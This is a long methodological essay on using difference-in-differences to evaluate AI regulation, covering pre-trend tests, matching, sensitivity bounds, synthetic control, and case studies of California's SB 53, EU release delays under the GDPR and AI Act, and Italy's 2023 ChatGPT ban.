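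Subtracting a fitted straight-line trend from the two-by-two estimate works better if the pre-period is long, because the slope becomes much more precise as the line gets longer. The corrected estimate has no bias from a straight-line trend, and its variance is

σ²(1/L + 1/m) + [(L + m)²/4] × 12σ²/[L(L² − 1)]

With four earlier periods this is 163, nearly twice the 84 for the uncorrected estimate when the slope is 2. With eight it is 78 for any slope, about the same as the best uncorrected window when the slope is 2. If an analyst can obtain eight comparable half-years, they are more useful for estimating the trend than for averaging into the baseline. However, the correction would be misleading if the trend changed shortly before the rule.

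### Matching on earlier outcomes

Some analysts use the earlier periods to choose comparison developers whose past scores resemble those of the treated developers. This matching can bias an estimate that would have been unbiased without it.

Suppose that parallel trends holds, and that lasting differences among comparison developers and the noise in a single half-year's score each have a standard deviation of 12 points. The treated developers average 40 and the comparison developers 30. The analyst keeps only comparison developers that scored 40 in the last half-year. On average, half of the 10 points by which they exceeded the comparison average was noise, so they fall back to 35 in the next period. The analyst then assumes that the treated developers would have fallen by the same amount without the rule, which adds 5 points to the estimated effect.

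In *Benefits and costs of matching prior to a Difference in Differences analysis*, Ham and Miratrix (2022) weigh this drawback against a benefit. Matching on past outcomes also makes the groups more alike in hidden traits that shape those outcomes, such as the size of a company's policy staff. The size of this benefit depends on reliability, the share of the variation in past scores that reflects lasting traits instead of noise. In the example, reliability is 0.5 for a single half-year and 0.8 for an average of four half-years, so matching on the average would cut the false effect from 5 points to 2.

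Matching can reduce bias when parallel trends fails. Suppose a hidden trait gives the treated developers their 10-point lead before the rule and would have given them a 20-point lead afterwards even without it. Without matching, the bias is 10 points. Matching on one half-year leaves half of the 20 points, so the bias is still 10, but matching on the four-period average reduces it to 4. Ham and Miratrix apply their guidelines to a study of Missouri schools whose scores were already declining before they changed principals, and conclude that matching on past scores probably made the estimate more credible.

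*Bias-Variance Tradeoff of Matching Prior to Difference-in-Differences* (Ge and Ham, 2026) shows that matching on characteristics other than past outcomes can raise the variance because it discards comparison units. In their model, matching on past outcomes as well always gives a lower variance than matching on those characteristics alone. With nine comparison developers, keeping only the three closest matches would raise the variance of the gap from 64 to 96, and three good matches may not exist. Matching is more promising for studies with dozens of comparison developers and several earlier scores for each.

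### Fixing the window and reporting the others

Analysts can't reliably choose the window from the data, so they should choose it before seeing the outcomes. They can estimate the noise level from earlier studies or a pilot, and the range of plausible slopes from knowledge of the industry. In the running example, if they believe the slope is at most 2 points per half-year in either direction, three periods give the smallest worst-case error, but two or four are almost as good. If slopes of 5 points are plausible, one or two periods are safer.

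The report should then show every window next to the chosen one:

| Earlier periods | Estimate | 95% interval | Bias from a slope γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | −7.2 to 31.2 | 1.5γ |
| 2 | 12.5 | −3.2 to 28.2 | 2γ |
| 3 | 9.0 | −5.3 to 23.3 | 2.5γ |
| 4 | 11.0 | −2.6 to 24.6 | 3γ |

Chen and colleagues do this in a single plot for a study of hospital admissions and medical spending among 652 patients. They show all 64 estimates of the first-period effect from different baselines and comparison groups, and they take the close agreement as a sign that parallel trends is plausible. In the running example, the estimates agree to within 3.5 points, but a slope of 2 would separate the one-period and four-period estimates by only 3 points on average.

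Chen and colleagues also propose a formal test that adds older restrictions step by step and stops when the estimate differs significantly from the one based on the last period alone. In the running example, the difference between the one-period and four-period estimates has a standard error of 6.9. Comparing them would detect a trend 80% of the time only if the slope was about 13 points per half-year, so this test is even weaker than the ordinary slope test.

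## Reporting how large a violation would overturn the result

The earlier half-years in the running example are too noisy to show whether the groups were on parallel trends, or to correct the estimate if they were not. The analyst can still use a sensitivity analysis to work out how far from parallel the trends would have to be to change the conclusion. The analyst reports a range of effects for each assumption about the trends, rather than a pass or fail as in a pre-trend test, and readers decide which assumption they believe.

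### Comparing later changes with earlier ones

Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, replace parallel trends with a limit on how much the violations after treatment can differ from those before it. Write δ(t) for the amount by which the gap would have moved between t = 0 and period t without the rule. Under parallel trends, δ(t) is zero in every later period. Their first restriction, relative magnitudes, is

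|δ(t+1) − δ(t)| ≤ M̄ × largest earlier |δ(s+1) − δ(s)|, for every t ≥ 0

Assume that, without the rule, the gap between treated and comparison developers would have changed from one period to the next by at most M̄ times its largest period-to-period change before the rule. Setting M̄ to 0 gives parallel trends. Rambachan and Roth suggest M̄ = 1 as a natural benchmark when there are about as many periods after treatment as before it.

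In the running example, the gap changed by +15, −11 and +1 before the rule, so the largest earlier change is 15. Measured from the last pre-period, the estimated effect is 12 points, the average of 10 and 14. In the worst case, the gap would have risen by 15M̄ in the first half-year after the rule and by another 15M̄ in the second. The bias is then 15M̄ in the first half-year and 30M̄ in the second, or 22.5M̄ on average. The lower end of the range of possible effects reaches zero when

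M̄ = 12/(1.5 × 15) = 0.53

This is the breakdown value. If the gap would have grown by 8 points in each of the two half-years without the rule, the rule may not have raised disclosure at all. Eight points is just over half the gap's largest earlier change, and two of the three earlier changes were bigger than that. A reader who assumes only that later disturbances were no larger than earlier ones therefore can't tell whether the rule raised or lowered disclosure.

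For comparison, *How Far Can Parallel Trends Bend Before DiD Breaks?* works through an example of states that expanded Medicaid in 2014 and finds a breakdown value between 1.5 and 2, accounting for sampling error.

The breakdown value depends on which effect the analyst reports. It is 10/15 = 0.67 for the first half-year alone and 14/30 = 0.47 for the second, because violations have had longer to build up. It also assumes the worst case, in which the violation grows by the maximum amount every half-year. If the gap instead jumped once and stayed there, the jump would have to be 12 points, or 0.8 of the largest earlier change, to cancel the average effect across the two half-years.

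An analyst who knows the direction of the violation can narrow the range of possible effects, because Rambachan and Roth's method can restrict the violation's sign as well as its size. If competition would have pushed the three treated developers to disclose less relative to the others, the bias is negative and the effect is at least 12 points, apart from noise. But the analyst then has to defend that claim about competition, a claim Anthropic made when it endorsed SB 53.

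### Allowing for sampling error

So far the calculation treats the estimated gaps as exact. Rambachan and Roth's confidence sets allow for noise in both the earlier and the later coefficients. In outline, the analyst:

1. picks a candidate value for the effect, such as zero;
2. checks whether any path of δ that obeys the restriction, combined with that effect, would fit all the estimated coefficients to within their noise;
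3. keeps the candidate if such a path exists, and repeats this for other values.

With relative magnitudes, the analyst doesn't know which earlier change was truly the largest, or whether it was a rise or a fall. The procedure therefore considers every possibility, six in the running example, and keeps every value that at least one of them allows. Noisy earlier data widen the resulting set, but make a pre-trend test easier to pass. Unlike Mikhaeil and Harshaw's intervals, the set doesn't depend on passing a test first.

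A simpler calculation approximates the widths. It allows for noise in the estimate of 12 but treats the largest earlier change of 15 as known.

| M̄ | Largest change allowed per half-year | Possible effects, ignoring noise | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12 | −7 to 31 |
| 0.25 | 3.8 | 6.4 to 17.6 | −10 to 34 |
| 0.53 | 8.0 | 0 to 24 | −16 to 40 |
| 1 | 15.0 | −10.5 to 34.5 | −27 to 51 |

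The interval contains zero even in the first row, so once noise is taken into account, no value of M̄ is small enough to establish the sign of the effect. Reporting only the 0.53 would make the result look more robust than it is.

The largest of the three earlier changes, 15 points, is a poor benchmark for violations of parallel trends. Even if trends had been exactly parallel, noise alone would have made it about 14 points on average. Adding earlier half-years doesn't fix this, because the largest of several noisy changes tends to grow as more are included. With eight earlier half-years, it would be roughly 19 points.

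With three treated developers, the confidence sets also depend on the same doubtful large-sample assumptions as Mikhaeil and Harshaw's intervals. An analyst can run the HonestDiD software with noise levels taken from a pilot or from the comparison developers, but the stated 95% coverage is then only as reliable as those noise levels.

### Limiting how sharply the trend can bend

Rambachan and Roth's second restriction suits slow drifts better than sudden shocks. It limits how much the slope of the differential trend can change from one period to the next:

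|[δ(t+1) − δ(t)] − [δ(t) − δ(t−1)]| ≤ M, for every t

If M is 0, the differential trend is a straight line and the analyst can subtract it, which gives the 9.8 ± 25 calculated earlier for the running example. If the slope can change by up to 1 point each half-year (M = 1), the trend-corrected estimate can be wrong by up to 4 points even without noise, and the interval widens slightly to ± 26. Leaving noise aside, the true effect could be zero once M reaches 9.8/4, or about 2.5 points, and negative beyond that.

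A longer pre-period does help here. The World Bank's blog Development Impact notes that it narrows the intervals when an analyst limits how sharply trends can diverge, and that it gives a difference in trends more time to emerge. With eight earlier half-years and M = 0, the ± 25 would fall to about ± 17.

The choice between the two restrictions should depend on which violation of parallel trends the analyst is worried about. moderndid's *Honest DiD Sensitivity Analysis*, a software guide, recommends relative magnitudes when the disturbances after treatment are probably similar in size to those before. Lawsuits and scandals might fit this case. Growth in a company's revenue or staff is more like a drift, so the other restriction may suit it better.

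Neither restriction protects much against an accelerating gap unless the analyst sets a generous limit. In the earlier example of a gap whose changes double every half-year, the last change is four times the largest one before the rule. An analyst who stopped at the benchmark of M̄ = 1 would rule out that path by assumption. Allowing it requires M̄ = 4, or an M of about 4.3 points.

Rambachan and Roth also combine the two ideas, limiting post-treatment bends to M̄ times the largest pre-treatment bend. In the running example, that largest bend is 26 points, from a rise of 15 to a fall of 11. If we extrapolate from the last pre-treatment change, we can no longer determine the sign of the effect once M̄ reaches 0.20.

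### Bounds from judgement about levels and groups

Rambachan and Roth build on Manski and Pepper's 2018 work on bounded variation, in which the analyst directly states a limit on how large a violation could believably be. Manski and Pepper studied American laws on carrying guns and used the largest violation before the laws took effect as a guide to setting this limit. They had outcomes for the whole population, so they did not have to allow for sampling error.

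They considered three kinds of bound, which answer different doubts. In the running example, with the averages for the whole pre-period and post-period, they look like this:

| What the analyst limits to K points | Possible effects | Sign lost at |
|---|---|---|
| How much more the treated developers would have changed than the others | 11 ± K | K = 11 |
| How far the treated developers would have moved from their earlier average of 40 | 22 ± K | K = 22 |
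| How far the treated developers would have been from the comparison average of 41 | 21 ± K | K = 21 |

The larger numbers in the last two rows don't mean the result is more robust under those bounds. It is hard to defend a K below about 11 in the second row, because the comparison developers moved by 11 points with no rule, or below about 10 in the third, because the treated developers were already 10 points ahead. The analyst can apply several bounds together and keep only the effects that satisfy all of them.

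Two imperfect comparison groups can also be used to bound the effect. Rambachan and Roth cite work by Ye, Keele, Hasegawa and Small for cases where the treated group's trend would have fallen between those of two other groups. Suppose fast-growing start-ups in the comparison group gained 15 points and established small developers gained 7. If the treated developers, who gained 22 points, would otherwise have gained between 7 and 15, the effect lies between 22 − 15 = 7 and 22 − 7 = 15 points. However, splitting nine developers into two groups makes each average noisier, and the analyst needs a reason to believe that the treated group's trend would have fallen between the other two.

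### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Wang, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs*, object that bounds from earlier trends give no account of why trends would differ, and that nobody can use them with only two periods. Their method, published in September, starts from a possible unmeasured cause. They write the bias it would produce as a product:

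bias = alignment × trend × selection × scale

- Selection measures how differently the cause is distributed in the treated and comparison groups.
- Trend is the square root of the share of variation in the comparison group's changes that the cause explains.
- Alignment is the correlation between the cause's influence on selection and its influence on the trend.
- Scale converts the result into the units of the outcome. With no measured characteristics to adjust for, it is the standard deviation of the comparison group's changes.

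Alignment and trend can't exceed 1, so the argument is mostly about selection. The analyst can then report a robustness value, which is the minimum strength a hidden cause would need to overturn the conclusion.

One example compares 584 American counties in states that raised the minimum wage in 2007 with 1,377 counties in states that didn't. The increase reduced teen employment by an estimated 2.77%, or 3.66% after adjusting for county characteristics. But the adjusted estimate for 2006, before the increase, was already a 3.8% fall. If a violation of parallel trends that large had recurred in 2007, it would account for the whole estimated effect.

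Adjusting for county characteristics changed the estimate by only 0.89 percentage points, which the product formula breaks down as 0.194 × 0.117 × 2.548 × 0.154. The change was small because the characteristics explained only 1.4% of the variation in employment trends among comparison counties, even though the two groups of counties differed a great deal on them (the selection term is 2.548). To change the estimate substantially, a hidden cause would have to predict the trends much better than these characteristics do, or differ far more between the two groups.

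In the running example, the comparison developers' changes have a standard deviation of 10.5. For a hidden cause to produce all 11 points of the two-by-two estimate, the first three factors must multiply to 11/10.5 = 1.05. If the cause explained a tenth of the variation in changes, the trend factor would be 0.32 and the selection factor would have to be at least 3.3, a bigger imbalance than the one between the two sets of counties.

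The method fails for a law with a size threshold. If the hidden cause is revenue, and no comparison developer earns as much as any treated one, the selection factor has no upper limit, and neither does the bias. The method is more useful for voluntary pledges, where signatories and refusers can resemble each other. Even there, a dozen developers are too few to estimate its factors reliably, so its main use is to make the analyst name the suspected cause and say how strong it would have to be to overturn the result.

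### A shock that arrives with the rule

Data from before the rule can't show the effect of an event that begins when the rule does and affects the groups differently, so a pre-trend test would miss it even with a thousand developers. The bounds on later changes cover such an event only if its effect on the difference between the groups is no larger than the analyst allowed for.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and there is evidence of such a shock within weeks. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the 13 models for the research organisation METR. On a logarithmic measure, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156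 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

OpenAI appears to be the developer most affected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved from GPT-5.3 onwards. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, attributes the improvement to OpenAI fixing its own pretraining problems and applying two years of accumulated research at once.

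Kaplan (2026) released Anthropic's loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. The two companies measured loss on different data, so their curves aren't directly comparable.

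Anthropic may have had its larger shock a little earlier. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate of that acceleration. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) argues that Anthropic's benchmark trend had a break in late 2025, similar to OpenAI's in 2024. If so, Anthropic sped up in the last half-year before the law, and another covered developer sped up in the first half-year after it.

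The size of the 2026 break is less certain than its timing. Techkoll gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, and says that two broad indexes of model capability show no matching break. Mowshowitz mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, but doubts that it is one.

This matters for a study of SB 53 because the law's main duties fall on the largest frontier developers, while many comparison developers never train models on that scale. Faster progress could bias the estimate in either direction. It could widen the disclosure gap if more capable models call for more safety tests and longer reports, or narrow it if releases come so quickly that staff have less time to document each one.

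If the shock mainly affected one company, the analyst can leave that company out and recalculate. The three treated developers in the running example gained 12, 21 and 33 points. Leaving out the third lowers the estimate from 11 to 5.5, while leaving out the first raises it to 16. If the developer with the 33-point gain was also the one whose research sped up, half of the estimate depends on a company whose gain has an obvious alternative explanation. Exact dates are only limited help in separating the two explanations, because SB 53 requires disclosures with each new model, so a developer's first report under the law may also be its first report on a model from the faster period.

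### When to change the design

If a plausible violation would overturn the result, or a known shock coincides with the rule, more calculations with the same comparison won't make the result credible. *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* suggests synthetic control as one fallback. The analyst weights the comparison developers so that their average follows the treated group's path before the rule, then uses the same weights afterwards to estimate what the treated group would have done without the rule.

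A synthetic control needs a long pre-period. Nine comparison developers give eight free weights, and four earlier half-years give only four scores to match, so a close fit could be luck. A good fit starts to be informative only when there are clearly more periods than free weights. For SB 53, that means starting in 2021 or earlier, before most of the disclosures existed. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010), the best-known application, used 19 earlier years and 38 other states to study California's tobacco programme. The treated developers' scores must also lie within the range of the others' scores, because no weighted average of scores below 40 can equal 40.

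Synthetic difference-in-differences relaxes that last requirement. It matches the shape of the earlier path and lets the levels differ by a constant, so the treated developers' 10-point lead is not a problem. It also gives more weight to the earlier periods that most resemble the later ones. But four noisy half-years are still too few to choose the weights from, and neither method removes a shock that hits only the treated developers when the rule begins.

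A covariate can sometimes do that. Rambachan and Roth describe a method by Freyaldenhoven, Hansen and Shapiro that uses a second variable, one that responds to the same confounding cause as the outcome but not to the rule. The analyst learns from the earlier periods how the two move together, then subtracts the part of the later change that the covariate predicts:

corrected effect = change in disclosure gap − λ × change in covariate gap

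Here λ is the earlier change in the disclosure gap divided by the earlier change in the covariate gap. In the running example, the disclosure gap rose from 4 to 9 points before the rule. Suppose the gap in research staff rose by 20 people over the same half-years and by another 24 after it. Then λ is 5/20 = 0.25, and the corrected effect is 12 − 0.25 × 24 = 6 points. But the earlier rise of 5 points has a standard error of 11.3, so the error in λ alone gives the correction a margin of about ±27 points.

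With a dozen developers, the analyst would need a covariate measured the same way for all of them in every period, with a clear difference in trend before the rule. Pretraining loss would be a natural choice for the 2026 shock, but the figures from OpenAI and Anthropic aren't comparable, and the analyst would also need figures from the comparison developers. Staff numbers are easier to find, but a law that makes companies hire compliance teams would change them.

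Documents can show why a developer acted, even for a single company. The analyst needs dated material that would be unlikely to exist if the rule hadn't mattered, such as a budget request that cites the statute, or a draft framework that gains a section soon after the legislature requires it. Suppose the analyst starts with a 50% probability that the law caused a new section, and thinks a memo citing the law would turn up 60% of the time if the law was the cause and 10% of the time if it wasn't. Finding the memo raises the probability to 86%.

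Public statements deserve less weight, because a company may want to credit a law it supported or to present new obligations as old habits. Anthropic called much of its SB 53 plan an evolution of existing practice, so the analyst can tell which parts were new only by comparing the plan with earlier versions of its framework. The analyst should also read the nine comparison developers' documents. If several of those developers added the same section in the same months, either something other than the law prompted it or they copied the covered companies. This evidence can show that a rule caused a particular change at a particular developer, but it can't be used to estimate an average effect in points.

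## Applying the procedure to EU rules and delayed model releases

Technology companies often blame European regulation when they release an AI product late in Europe or not at all. Meta, for instance, withheld a multimodal version of its Llama model but still offered text-only versions. The Irish Examiner's *Meta blames 'unpredictable' regulators* links the decision to doubts about whether the model complied with the GDPR. Difference-in-differences can test part of the broader claim that EU rules delay or block frontier models, but not the best-supported part.

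### What GovAI counted

In June 2026 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of the models in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the US release. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

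Few of these delays kept Europeans from the best model at the time. British users never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. EU users waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it ranked highest, but software developers in the EU could build on it from the same day as Americans. An analyst has to decide whether to count a model as delayed when only its web version was late.

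GovAI lists 68 cases. These are probably pairs of a model and a market, because 11% of 375 is about 41 and 7% is about 26, which add up to about 67. A model that reached both markets late would therefore count twice. A product can also be missing from both markets at once. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's video tool Sora was available in neither the EU nor the UK.

GovAI used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each case. It tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation, chiefly data protection law and especially its limits on training with personal data. It attributed nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or blocked any model, although Figueiredo (2026) notes in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* that the researchers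 warned enforcement could create barriers later.

Public sources can disagree about the cause of a delay. In autumn 2024, OpenAI launched ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode in the UK but not in the EU. Kroet suggested the GDPR as a possible reason, while the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) linked the delay to the AI Act. Kroet also cites experts who thought companies might be holding products back to pressure policymakers. GovAI would have to be wrong about 22 of its 56 cases before regulation stopped explaining a majority. Random mistakes are unlikely to produce that many errors, but if companies blame regulators because it is convenient, the errors would tend to overstate the role of regulation.

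### A design for the AI Act

The GDPR has applied since 25 May 2018, and GovAI's data begin the following month. The UK kept broadly the same law after leaving the EU. The data therefore contain no period before the GDPR and no European market without such a law, so the claim that data protection delays model releases has to rely on GovAI's reading of individual cases.

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models are more suitable because they began in August 2025 and don't apply in the UK. For each release, the analyst records whether it reached the EU later than the US or not at all, and does the same for the UK. The analyst then compares the share of releases delayed or withheld in the EU with the share in the UK, and measures how much the gap changed after August 2025.

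All four developers are treated, so the comparison is between two markets, the EU and Britain, instead of two groups of developers. This removes the effect of anything that delays a model equally in both markets, such as a shortage of chips. It doesn't remove the effect of language support, because a model that works well only in English is ready for Britain but not for most of the EU. The US can't serve as the comparison market because delays are measured from the American release date, which makes the American delay rate zero by definition.

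### Is the UK a fair comparison?

The best argument for using the UK as the comparison is that its data protection law is similar to the EU's. But GovAI thinks regulatory barriers were higher in the EU because authorities there enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applies to language models. As that clarification arrives, EU delays should fall faster than British ones, with or without the AI Act. The comparison would then wrongly attribute to the Act a reduction in delays that came from data protection authorities.

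If Taylor Wessing is right about why OpenAI delayed Advanced Voice Mode in the EU, the AI Act was already delaying a product almost a year before the duties for general-purpose models began. Counting that delay in the pre-period would then make the earlier EU–UK gap too large and hide part of the Act's later effect. If OpenAI held the feature back because of the GDPR instead, the delay belongs in the pre-period.

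Companies may also treat the EU and the UK as one region. When Meta tested facial recognition against scam advertisements, it left identity checks out of the trial in the EU, the UK, Texas and Illinois, according to Taylor Wessing. If a company responded to the AI Act by delaying a model in the EU and the UK together, subtracting the UK delay from the EU delay would remove the effect entirely. A company might instead hold back the release everywhere until its European paperwork was ready, and the data would show no delay.

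*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) examines when companies carry EU rules into other markets. According to the paper, they are less likely to do so if regulatory costs lead them to move investment away from the EU. This spillover may therefore be weakest among companies that withdraw, whose behaviour a study of delays is also most likely to detect.

### Delays that had almost disappeared

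GovAI finds that delays and non-releases generally became rarer. It suggests this was because the companies had turned from research groups into commercial firms with proper compliance departments, and because regulators had made the rules clearer. In the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model reached the EU or the UK late.

A difference-in-differences estimate is unreliable here because two rates that both fall to zero can't keep a constant gap between them. Suppose the Act had no effect, and the EU–UK gap was 6, 4.5, 3 and 1.5 percentage points in the four half-years before its duties began, then zero in the two half-years after. The average gap fell from 3.75 points to 0, so the ordinary estimate is −3.75 points, which wrongly suggests that the Act sped up releases. Subtracting the earlier straight-line trend also gives a wrong result. The line predicts a gap of 0 and then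 −1.5 points, so the corrected estimates are 0 and +1.5 points, and the Act appears to have started causing delays.

If no public release in those five months reached Europe later than the US, the Act can't have delayed any of them relative to the US, and no comparison group is needed to show this. Statistical inference is needed only to predict future releases. For example, 40 releases with no delays would be compatible with an underlying delay rate of up to about 7%, or higher if the releases weren't independent. For the Act's early months, the count of delays is better evidence than the difference-in-differences estimate.

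However, GovAI excludes models that companies gave only to selected organisations, such as GPT 5.5 Cyber, Claude Mythos and GPT Rosalind, so it leaves out some of the most capable systems. If companies restrict the models that would otherwise have faced the longest European delays, the measured delay rate falls while European access gets worse.

The period also ends before the Commission could fine anyone. Data from after August 2026 will reflect a simultaneous shock from US export controls, which led Anthropic to withdraw both the widely available Fable and the restricted version of Mythos. Controls that treat the EU and the UK alike cancel out in the comparison, but an exemption for the UK alone would look like an effect of the AI Act. An analyst should therefore record withdrawals under export controls separately from delays.

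At the same time, the European Parliament was considering changes to make data rules more workable for AI development, according to *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026). If those changes shorten delays while enforcement of the AI Act lengthens them, the estimate will show only the net effect.

### How large an effect could the data reveal?

GovAI's headline rates cover all eight years together, so a power calculation needs assumptions about when the releases and the EU's extra cases occurred. An even pace of releases would put 39 of the 375 after August 2025. Companies now release models faster than in 2018, so suppose 75 came after that date and 300 before. Suppose also that the EU's extra 15 or so cases all fell in the earlier period and that no model reached the UK late but the EU on time. The gap between the EU and UK in the earlier period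 is then 15/300, or 5 percentage points.

Each release scores 1 if only the EU had to wait and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. If the gap stayed the same and releases were independent, the standard error of the estimate would be

√[0.0475(1/300 + 1/75)] = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points

But a company uses the same lawyers and launch strategy across its releases. The second row of the table allows for a modest correlation of 0.1 between releases by the same company in the same period, in addition to any lasting differences between companies. It assumes that each company made a quarter of the releases.

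| Releases within a company and period | Standard error | Estimate needed for significance at 5% | Effect detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.8 points | 5.5 points | 9 points |
| Correlation of 0.1 | 5.6 points | 10.9 points | 18 points |

To produce an effect of 9 percentage points, the Act would have to delay about seven of the 75 later releases in the EU but not in the UK. An effect of 18 points would require about 14 such delays and raise the rate of EU-only delays from 5% to 23%. That is about twice the 11% of releases that GovAI found delayed or withheld in the EU for all reasons combined. This data could therefore be used to detect a very large drop in European access, but not the effect of a rule that delayed 5% of models.

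Even the second row is optimistic, because it assumes the analyst knows the correlation. It is safer to calculate one change in the EU–UK gap for each company and test those four numbers. With four changes, the sign-change test can't give a p-value below 2/16 = 0.125, even if all four companies began withholding every model from the EU.

A t-test on the four companies' changes can produce smaller p-values, but it fails when only one company reacts. If Meta's EU-UK gap widens by x points and the other three companies' gaps don't change, the average change is x/4 and its standard error is also x/4. However large x is, the t-statistic is 1 and the p-value is 0.39. This pattern is quite possible because Meta's rate over the eight years was 11 points higher in the EU than in the UK, compared with 4 points for all four companies together.

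Adding companies would improve such a study more than adding earlier years. With six companies that sell in all three markets, the smallest possible p-value of the sign-change test falls to 2/64, or about 0.03. Earlier years would help less because most releases from 2018 to 2021 came from research groups that had not yet begun to sell chatbots.

### Millions of records that name a law or don't

Hugging Face has plenty of data, but few records mention the AI Act. The November 2026 study by Mojica-Hanke and colleagues covered more than 4.2 million documentation pages, a million discussions and 73 million logged changes. A search for the Act's name, number and abbreviation produced 3,332 matches, but two coders discarded more than half as irrelevant or not in English. Many of the discarded matches contained "AIA", which is also the code for Arosi, a language of the Solomon Islands. The coders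 kept 1,394 documentation pages, 41 discussions and 132 logged changes.

Most of the 1,012 model pages that name the Act contain little information about developers' behaviour. On 94% of them, the owner claims to comply or says that users are responsible for complying, often in only a sentence or two. One user opened 10 of the 15 discussion threads that alleged violations.

Mentions of the Act would be a poor outcome measure for difference-in-differences even if there were more of them, because nobody could name the Act before it existed. Suppose an analyst tracks 1,000 covered developers and 1,000 exempt ones. Before the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, none of them mentions it, so the gap between the groups is zero in every earlier period and passes any pre-trend test. Because the gap had to be zero, it gives no information about whether the two groups' documentation was otherwise improving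 at the same rate.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 covered developers and 10 of 1,000 exempt developers mention the Act after its duties begin. Difference-in-differences gives an effect of 5% − 1% = 4 percentage points. The true effect on mentions among covered developers is 5 points, because none of them would have named the Act if it didn't exist. Subtracting the exempt group's mentions makes the estimate 1 point too low, and neither figure measures whether developers tested their models more carefully or documented them better.

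The Act's public summaries of training data have the same defect. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* checks whether developers publish them and how complete they are, which is useful for judging compliance. But the summaries follow a template that the EU issued in 2025, so their absence before then can't serve as a pre-treatment trend.

An analyst would do better to measure something developers could already do before the law, such as naming the sources of their training data. Hugging Face keeps dated versions of its pages, so the analyst could apply the same scoring guide to several years of them. Open-source providers exempt from technical documentation might supply thousands of comparison units. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues collected the September 2026 versions of the pages and only the titles and messages of logged changes, and did not attempt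 this analysis.

Their search found one clear statement about conduct. The owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two image generators, wrote in a discussion that they had retired both models, partly to prepare for the Act's requirements in 2026. This resembles the documentary evidence that can tie a decision to a rule, although the owners also said they wanted to simplify their range of models.

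### Many treated users in Italy

Studies of Italy's ChatGPT ban come closer to having the large samples for which economists developed these methods. Italy's data protection authority blocked the service over privacy concerns on 1 April 2023 and lifted the ban late that month. The ban came suddenly and applied to everyone in the country at once, which greatly reduces the problems of anticipation and self-selection.

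*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compared software developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal, using the public GitHub activity of 88,022 people. The data cover the eight weeks before Italy's ChatGPT ban, the four weeks of the ban and the four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced output, measured by new projects and code contributions, by 6.4%, and reduced the learning of new programming languages by 8.4%. When access returned, activities such as reviewing other people's code rose by 9.6%.

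Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied the same ban using data on more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They compared four working days before the ban with four after it and found no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced users. Less experienced users became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days without ChatGPT. By contrast, Bonabi and colleagues found that having ChatGPT increased novices' productivity the most.

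The different window lengths could explain part of the disagreement. Bonabi and colleagues point out that software takes longer than a few days to design, write and test. But a longer window is also more exposed to a differential trend. The middle of their eight-week pre-period is six weeks before the middle of the ban, while the middles of Kreitmeir and Raschky's two periods are one week apart. If Italian output had been drifting down by 0.5% a week relative to the other countries, the bias would be 0.5 points in the shorter study and about 3 points in the longer one, nearly half the longer study's estimated effect on output.

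The evidence on earlier trends differs in the same way. An early version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), plots daily event-study coefficients and shows fewer software releases in the first two working days of the ban. A daily plot can reveal a sudden change just before a ban, but the later version covers only four working days before it, too few to reveal a slow drift. Eight weeks of data before the ban allow seven weekly coefficients, each averaged over thousands of people, so a pre-trend test can detect drifts that it would miss with three treated developers.

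Those thousands of people still live in only a few countries. Anything else that affected Italian programmers in April 2023 would affect the whole treated group, and adding more users would not average it out. If an analyst treats each country as one unit and assumes that Italy is no noisier than the others, Lau and Li's test with two comparison countries requires an estimate of √(1 + 1/2) × 12.7 = 15.6 times the standard deviation of the comparison countries' changes. A fall of 6.4% would pass only if the changes in France and Portugal were within about 0.6 percentage points of each other. Kreitmeir and Raschky use three comparison countries, which reduces the multiple to about 5, and they report that no single one of the three drives their results.

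Both studies also measure the loss of one product rather than of all AI assistance. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, still worked in Italy, and they found tentative signs that Italians turned to tools that disguise a user's location. Bonabi and colleagues tested for such workarounds and concluded that they probably did not change the results much.

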